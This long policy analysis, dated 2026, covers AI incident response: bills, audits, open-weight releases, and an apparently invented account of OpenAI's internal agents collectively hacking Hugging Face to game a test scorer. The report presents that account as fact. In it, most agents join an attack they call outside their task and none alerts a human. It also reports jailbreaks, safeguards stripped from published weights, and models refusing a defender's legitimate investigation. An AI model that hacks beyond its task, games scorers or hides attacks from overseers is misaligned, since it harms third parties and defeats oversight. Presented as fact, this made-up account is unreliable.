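Congress could replace such letters with a regular procedure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require companies to report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews. They introduced the bill seven weeks after publishing a draft, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls fast for Congress on any subject.

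The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act followed in the autumn. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4. The table compares them with the original FRONTIER Act, as described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and with a Senate draft reported in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

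| Proposal | What an official could stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A company's AI development, if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Very high threshold |
| Senate draft, September | An unsafe model | Would override state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model without approval | Approval applies at release |
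| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model, or growth in capabilities beyond a limit the government sets | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of these proposals. An official could hardly have used the original FRONTIER Act to halt OpenAI's tests in early July, because nothing visible at the time looked like an imminent catastrophe. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have applied to a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The SAFE AI Act would have been the most likely to help, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where one of them might have heard about the message board. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a financial reason to look for warning signs themselves.

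Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. OpenAI already had ways to stop its tests and used them once it understood what was happening, so the bill would help more with a company that had never built such controls.

Congress has moved slowly on AI legislation since July. A Senate committee postponed its vote to September because its members couldn't agree, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. The House committee that received the FRONTIER Act had not held a hearing on it by mid-September. Obernolte told a conference that month that lawmaking was "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

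### What only governments can do

Only a government can impose rules on every developer in its territory, including those that would never adopt them voluntarily. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system modeled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable threat.

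Anything that later weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For example, if the company had argued that its model couldn't help an amateur attack a power grid, a test showing that it could would count even if nobody had been harmed. The company would have to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to make the same repair.

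That definition of an incident would catch near misses better than SB 53's, and the shared repair would let competitors learn from one company's failure. But the regime covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the internal model that attacked Hugging Face. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use.

Companies need some of the government's secret intelligence on weapons to decide what their classifiers should block, and agencies need to know what suspicious users are asking the models. Hersman proposes a permanent center where company and government staff with security clearances would exchange this information and run classified evaluations. She would start with biology, because the channels for sharing information about cyberattacks are better developed and a comparable shock in biology may be close.

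The center would face practical problems. Security clearances take a long time and are limited to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. A company that shares sensitive weapons information may break export laws, so it is safer for the company to say nothing. Hersman proposes legal protection for reports made in good faith and a ban on officials using the shared data to punish companies. Companies may find it hard to trust that ban so soon after the June order.

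Governments are also responsible for protecting infrastructure. In his June 2 order, Trump told the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems within 30 days and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and distribute patches in order of priority. Open-source maintainers could use that kind of help with their backlog of reports from Project Glasswing. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

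Finally, governments can negotiate with each other. Hersman thinks a joint international body would take too long to set up, so she would build on existing links, such as the one between the US and UK testing institutes. Recent decisions have made cooperation harder. The June order cut off users in allied as well as hostile countries. Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and formal EU proceedings against two American companies would add to that dispute.

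### Speed, expertise and politics

How quickly a government can act depends on which power it uses. The US Commerce Department had Fable 5 withdrawn within three days of launch, while Congress has spent six months on legislation without passing any. The EU's powers fall between the two in speed, and some of the Commission's slowness comes from following due process. Before it imposes a fine, it has to state its legal basis, let the companies answer and show them its findings, and the same rules apply to every developer. Anthropic had none of those protections in June. Due process also makes a court more likely to uphold the Commission's decision, but it does not explain why the Commission took until October to ask its first questions.

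Governments also lack specialists, partly because AI companies pay far more. Among the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, but two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hiring from the companies can also be difficult. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become director of CAISI, but was in the job for only four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for one of a handful of developers, so a government that rules out everyone with such ties has few candidates left.

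CAISI has no permanent basis in law, which makes it easy to reorganize. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that by October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. An official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

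Bringing the testers closer to the president's advisers could save time in an emergency, but it also makes it harder to trust a finding against a company the president dislikes or in favor of one he likes. Anthropic has been in open conflict with the administration for much of 2026, and Just Security noted speculation in June that the government had singled it out for that reason. Political priorities can also change quickly. WLRN reports that Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax" three months after his administration pulled two models on national security grounds. A testing institute with its own legal mandate and a fixed term for its director would be less exposed to such changes, but the draft bills to make CAISI permanent had not passed when it signed its agreements in May.

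## What auditors, researchers, hosting companies and other outsiders can do

An outsider can act only on what it controls or can see. A victim controls its own servers, a cloud company controls its customers' accounts, and a software maker controls its own code, so each can act without asking the developer. Auditors usually need the developer's permission, because the developer holds the evidence they want.

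### A victim that acted first

Hugging Face was able to respond to an attack without knowing whose model was behind it. It cut off the attackers a week before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. In its first public account, on July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had closed the flaws the attackers used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.

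Hugging Face relied heavily on AI. Language models sorted its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days. The clean-up was less precise. According to a commentary from SANS, a security training institute, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because stray code from the agents' test looked just like an intruder's hidden tools.

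Hugging Face may also have been lucky. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because of something outside the attack. Activity had dropped a good deal by the time Hugging Face ended the attack by locking out the remaining agents on July 13. Nobody knows how well its defences would have worked against all 700 agents for another day.

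Other victims may not notice a quiet intrusion, and the developer is more likely to find it, if it looks. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching its own records. Sophos, a security company, calls this the key difference from the Hugging Face case and credits Anthropic for it, but adds that the timeline could have been better.

### Safeguards that refused the defender

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, as Forlini reports. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. According to Fortune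 (2026), the switch got even more attention than the break-in.

Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to let people investigate break-ins, so the refusals were a failure by its own standard. Such refusals are hard to prevent because a record of an attack contains the same commands as a plan for one. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, described a similar overlap to Axios. Amazon's researchers had found software flaws by asking questions defenders ordinarily ask, and she argued that all models need to help defenders in this way.

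Hugging Face complained that its attacker was bound by no usage policy while its own work was blocked, but it also wrote that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. That seems right, because safeguards mainly hold back attackers who need the best model or who lack the engineers and hardware to run another one. Hugging Face had those resources and so lost little time, and a skilled attacker who had them would also lose little. But a small hospital under attack lacks them, and a refusal could leave it with no AI help at all.

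Checking who the user is would solve part of the problem. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program, according to OpenAI (2026), but only after the attack. A company that applies during a break-in must wait for approval while the attacker keeps going. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and test in advance a model they can run themselves, and SANS agrees that asking a provider for an exception is no substitute. Developers could help smaller organizations by approving the specialist firms those organizations call in after a break-in.

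### Hosting and cloud companies

A hosting company can sometimes help without knowing that an AI model is involved. The agents launched part of the attack from a computing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had rented and left open to the internet. Modal's own systems were intact. METR reports that Hugging Face contacted Modal on July 13 to get the agents locked out.

However, each host sees only its own part of an attack. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. Each service could have closed the account if someone had warned it, but could not have recognized the whole operation from the activity on its own machines.

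A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model can also stop offering it. The effect is limited because customers can often get the same model from the developer or another cloud company. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had a much larger effect by going to the government.

Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another reason. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he also spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials. At 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal order followed that afternoon, and users had lost access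 by about 10 p.m.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. That makes its warning more credible, though it doesn't make the finding more serious. As the Miami Herald points out, a cloud company that can set off export controls with a phone call has new leverage over the AI companies that depend on it. A company could make such a call to win a better contract, so officials would need to check the report independently before acting on it.

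### Software makers and DNA suppliers

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, a product that stores and passes on software packages. Only its maker, JFrog, could fix it for every customer, including any other AI developer that uses it to isolate test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how OpenAI and JFrog reproduced the flaws together and checked the patches. By July 28, JFrog had released a version whose notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws (Willison, 2026).

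A repair of this kind works against any model or human attacker, but only for customers who install it. Each repair closes only one route, as OpenAI found when its agents got back online in July.

Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and compare the order with the genetic sequences of known toxins and pathogens before they fill it. Someone who has obtained dangerous advice from a model may still need to buy DNA, so screening can stop a plot that the model's safeguards failed to prevent.

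Wittmann and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening programs no longer recognized the genes for them. They told the programs' makers before publishing and worked with them on patches, after which the programs detected on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. This coordinated disclosure went well partly because only a few companies had to act. But screening protects only as well as the least careful supplier, because a customer turned away by one company can try another.

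### Independent researchers

Amazon's researchers had a chief executive who could reach the Treasury secretary the same day. An academic with the same finding may not know whom to call, and may have broken the developer's terms of service just by running the test. Developers can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue, even if the researcher only wanted to report a flaw.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes to how flaws in AI systems are reported. Researchers would use a standard form to describe a flaw, how to reproduce it and which systems it affects. Developers would run reporting programs that cover more than ordinary security bugs, and would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw. A trick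 that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programs for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, not to take legal action over that testing, and to relax terms of service that forbid it. The promise covers only systems the adopting company controls.

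Neither proposal fully removes the legal risk. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor, and research on weapons may break laws that have nothing to do with the company. Safe harbours should therefore help most with research into flaws in safeguards against hacking. A researcher who suspects that a model can provide dangerous information about pathogens would be wise to go to a government tester before trying to prove it.

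### Employees

Employees often know about a danger before outsiders do, and can warn people outside the company if the law protects them. The three US states with frontier AI laws differ on this protection. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue a company that retaliates against them, and a court can order the company to stop and to pay their legal fees. California mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be covered.

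New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois's law has the most extensive ones, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Large developers there must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and summarize the reports for officers and directors every quarter. Employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general.

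These rules work well when managers have ignored a concern for months. They would have helped less with OpenAI's message board, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the team that saw it in May was afraid to speak, and a quarterly summary might not have arrived before the July break-in.

Some employees have warned the public by resigning. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports'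 *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

People who give up a well-paid job to issue a warning deserve to be taken seriously. But a general warning gives officials little they can check, and someone who has left the company can't see what its next model does. If many careful people followed Bengio's advice and left, the companies would lose the staff most likely to notice and report something odd. In an emergency, a specific report from a current employee is usually more useful than a resignation, though a resignation may do more to change the law.

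### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The most detailed outside study of a dangerous incident so far was conducted at OpenAI by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. On July 29, they and the company agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and what the models did and why. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

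OpenAI at first planned for two days. The investigators kept asking for more complete data, and the company invited them back twice.

| Visit (2026) | Agent transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence; the full record of the message board arrived late on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity | How agents reasoned about ethics, but not how well they coordinated |
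| August 15–16 | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% | How hundreds of agents organized large joint projects |

An investigation that had ended on schedule would have missed most of the story, including how organized the agents were.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found a somewhat different motive. Most of the agents wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they already knew how to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject answers they had not earned. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so it is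 less certain that interest in the scorer was more common than that both motives were common.

The findings on ethics are more worrying. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. One refused after recognizing the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group. In all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

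Some of those few agents reasoned that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it. OpenAI could easily give agents a channel for reporting other agents, which would remove the second excuse, but a developer shouldn't assume that an agent willing to join an attack would use it.

The investigators also concluded that the test itself had made matters worse, since its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the required way. OpenAI had asked the investigators to add only one question, which was whether the test had contributed. The answer is useful to anyone who designs such tests, but it also puts some of the blame on the test.

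### Independence on the developer's terms

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they worked on its premises, relied on data its staff had collected, and could not run the main model or search the company's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. They wrote that it had not, except in cases marked in the text.

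The investigators also used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, most of it to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. They caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using another company's model would have reduced the risk of deception, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential data leave the company.

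Even so, the investigators had some independence. They told OpenAI that its first sets of data were too thin to support confident conclusions, and they published findings that were embarrassing to the company. The terms were also better than in METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, when a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for the published text, as METR (2025) disclosed at the top of that review.

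The main weakness is that OpenAI chose the questions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt it had given the agents, and concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. METR and Redwood covered the instructions only in outline and could not assess the monitoring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results.

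An outside investigation is too slow to stop an attack. METR and Redwood published their findings 44 days after this attack ended. But a company may look harder at its own records when it expects an outside review. Anthropic found its January intrusion while preparing material for METR.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 will make annual independent audits mandatory for large frontier developers, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

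The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer except a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a guide by the software reseller Carahsoft. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

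These rules do more to give auditors access than to make them financially independent of the developer. The developer still hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A state agency could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself.

Much of a compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, rather than whether the model is dangerous, so a company with a vague framework will find it easier to pass. Audits should be most useful in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could give a second interpretation of the company's rule, though possibly many months after the release.

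According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the late start gives auditors about a year and a half to build up expertise. They will need that time because few people outside the developers have done this kind of work, and it takes a lot of effort. Three specialists spent six days at OpenAI to understand one week of the company's tests.

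## When the model's weights are already public

Developers could stop, restrict or patch their models in 2025 and 2026 because the models ran on servers they controlled. Once a developer has published the weights, it has no logs of what people do with their copies. It can't ban a user, make anyone install a safer version or recall the old one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such options as permanently lost.

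On August 14, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. It published them on August 28.

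Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that the model of that name has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Further training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same thing. Testing a model before publication measures what it can do at the time, but someone may later train it to do more.

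### How long the safeguards last

A downloaded model has only the safeguards in its weights, mainly its training to refuse. These safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally declined a task, the testers simply asked again.

Irregular, which also runs hacking tests for Anthropic, tried GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for a model with published weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic altered the model's weights, which weakened its refusals but left most of its normal abilities intact. Anthropic sells competing models and doesn't publish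 their weights, so it has an interest in this result. But US government testers came to a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. They thought it might resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese models, but NIST warns that people who run a published model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. But the paper also notes that 10,000 steps is still not much retraining, and that a few thousand more would cost an attacker very little.

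*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether filtering caused the resistance to retraining. Different weights can produce the same behavior, and some make retraining slower. The researchers changed an unfiltered model's weights without changing its behavior, and with little compute they reproduced the apparent resistance of a filtered model. If they are right, a model that is slow to relearn a subject may already contain the information that filtering was meant to keep out.

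Few other tools are available. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems and find little research on safety tools made for published weights. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that attackers will have the model without its safeguards.

### What each actor can still do

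The developer has its best chance to act before it publishes the weights. It can test the model with the safeguards removed and after further training on dangerous tasks, since users will be able to do both. A high score on a test of finding software flaws may overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar code. When Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source software, code that the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

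If the tests go badly, the developer can delay publication or cancel it. Z.ai's two weeks were short for this purpose. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai's systems had found 2,436 flaws in open-source projects by mid-August, of which the company had publicly disclosed 53. Some of the undisclosed flaws may already have had patches, but many maintainers were probably still working on fixes when everyone else got a model they could use to look for the same flaws.

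After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still withhold the next version and warn users about misuse of the current one. It also keeps some influence over companies that respect its license, though criminals can ignore the terms. For example, GLM-5.3's license requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially.

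A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delist a model, which makes it harder for new users to find. The site would have to act quickly. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of models, posted copies of GLM-5.3 on the day the weights came out. Hugging Face could remove those too, but not the copies on its users' own machines.

Cloud companies can refuse to run the model. This works better for large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes in full, and even the smallest compressed version, which performs noticeably worse, needs 217. But Cornelißen calculates that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a medium-sized version, and a criminal group could afford one. Cloud companies also may not know what their customers run on rented machines.

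Governments can keep a model out of their own systems, though the US government was slow to do this across all its civilian agencies. The Department of Agriculture and several other agencies blocked DeepSeek around the end of January 2025, with Agriculture doing so on January 28, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The Department of Homeland Security ordered all civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products almost 18 months later, on July 24, 2026, and didn't publish the order until October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* describes the department's concerns as mostly about data reaching China, rather than dangerous capabilities. Private downloads remain legal, according to TechRadar's *US Government issues order to remove all DeepSeek products and third-party services*.

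On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed extending this approach to all Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to bar the models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their investigation may already have had some effect. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding company Cursor, which built one of its models on a Chinese one, told the committees it would explore phasing out such models.

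A general ban would be harder to defend in court. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, and suggests purchasing rules instead. Those rules can protect agencies and contractors from a model that leaks data or contains hidden flaws, but they don't protect a hospital from an attacker who uses the model. The hospital needs better-protected systems, whichever model the attacker has.

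### The order of steps for a biology tool

O'Brien and colleagues work through an invented scenario in which a developer is about to release a new version of an AI tool that users can fine-tune to design viruses. More of the new version's designs would work, and some would look so unlike known pathogens that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders would miss them.

Academic researchers discover this while testing the new version. They tell the company, which reports it to the government's coordinator. If the company doesn't report it, the researchers go to the coordinator themselves. The coordinator informs the department that leads on biological threats, which confirms the finding in a defense laboratory while other agencies work out which pathogens someone could make. Over the longer term, officials may ask the developer to limit the tool to people with an institutional affiliation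 and a reasonable purpose. DNA suppliers and researchers develop screening that doesn't depend on resemblance to known pathogens, and government scientists explore using the tool to design vaccines and antibodies faster.

In the scenario, many other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, and some might publish it. O'Brien and colleagues list access limits among the longer-term responses, which is too late if the developer is about to publish the weights. In that case, the developer would have to hold back the new version as soon as the researchers reported the problem, before any laboratory had confirmed it. If the weights were already public, officials would have to skip the access limits and rely on screening and medical countermeasures, which help regardless of who has the tool. Screening seems feasible, since software makers patched a similar weakness in 2025. Developing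 a new vaccine would probably take too long.

### How much time defenders get

The lag between the best closed models and the best models with published weights gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare after a capability first appears. The lag varies by test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI has fewer of these tests and treats them as weaker evidence. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

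In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag for writing exploits. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Suppose a closed model with a new hacking skill appears today and defenders start using it at once. The table compares the time they would have with two figures from Project Glasswing. Anthropic waits at most 135 days before publishing a flaw's details, and open-source maintainers patched about 3.2 reported flaws a day between May and November 2026, ending with a backlog of 4,458.

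| Lag | Days available | Days left after a 135-day disclosure period | Flaws patched at the 2026 rate | Share of the November backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 122 | None; 13 days short | About 400 | 9% |
| 6 months | 183 | 48 | About 590 | 13% |
| 7 months | 213 | 78 | About 690 | 15% |

Volunteers would clear less than a sixth of the backlog even with the longest lag and no new reports. The disclosure figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the finder reports every flaw on the first day.

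Companies with paid security staff can do far more in the same time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. For these companies, getting fixes to users may be harder than writing them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches.

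Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This delay protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix itself. Defenders may have months to find and fix flaws before a published model can find them too, but much less time to get each fix installed.

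### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights creates the same problem as publishing them. Defenders also lose the time they usually have before public models catch up with the newest private ones, because a thief can take the newest model, including one the developer considers too dangerous to sell.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would find it almost impossible to undo the release or theft of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

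A small group of thieves may keep the weights to themselves, so authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further. Barnett sees this as an advantage over public release, but thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that the group had made no more copies. If the theft stays secret, defenders may not know they are in danger. SB 53 generally covers a theft only after someone has been hurt, so until then defenders largely depend on the developer's willingness to tell them. If the stolen model was available only to selected defenders, the developer also has good reason to give more defenders access, because the restriction no longer keeps the model from the thieves.

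### The case for publishing

Published weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. Irregular and Anthropic could test GLM-5.3 as they chose, but METR and Redwood could not run the main model in the Hugging Face break-in themselves. AISI also relies on published weights for some of its safety research.

Defenders also benefit from public weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, and Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own software. Defenders who run a private copy can't lose access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. A private copy can also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

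Publishing weights also spreads power more widely. Garbarino and Moolenaar, who want to restrict Chinese models, acknowledged in a July letter that published weights offer an alternative to "reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers", according to a statement from the House Committee on Homeland Security. Their November report recommended a national program to develop American models with published weights.

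But attackers get the same benefits. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The repair figures support Papadatos in the short term, at least for organizations that depend on volunteers or have few security staff.

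Most of the benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers publish a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks, which would keep safer models open. A developer could also publish a dangerous model later, after defenders have used it to repair their systems. Waiting disadvantages defenders who have no access in the meantime, but the developer can end the delay at any time, whereas publishing the weights is irreversible.

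## Deciding when to resume training or release

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can lift its own restrictions whenever it likes. Customers and the company's researchers usually want the model back quickly, while the people a premature restart might harm have no say and may not know a decision is due. OpenAI faced this decision several times with its Astra models between August and November 2026.

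### What a developer should show first

Before lifting a restriction, a developer should be able to explain what caused the problem. In July, OpenAI repaired a service that its agents had compromised, then restarted its cybersecurity tests without asking why the agents had attacked the service. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

The developer should also have tested the fix, preferably on problems that its engineers did not use to design it. It needs monitoring that would catch a recurrence and a tested way to stop the model. Someone outside the product team should also agree that training or release can resume, because the product team is under pressure to meet a launch date.

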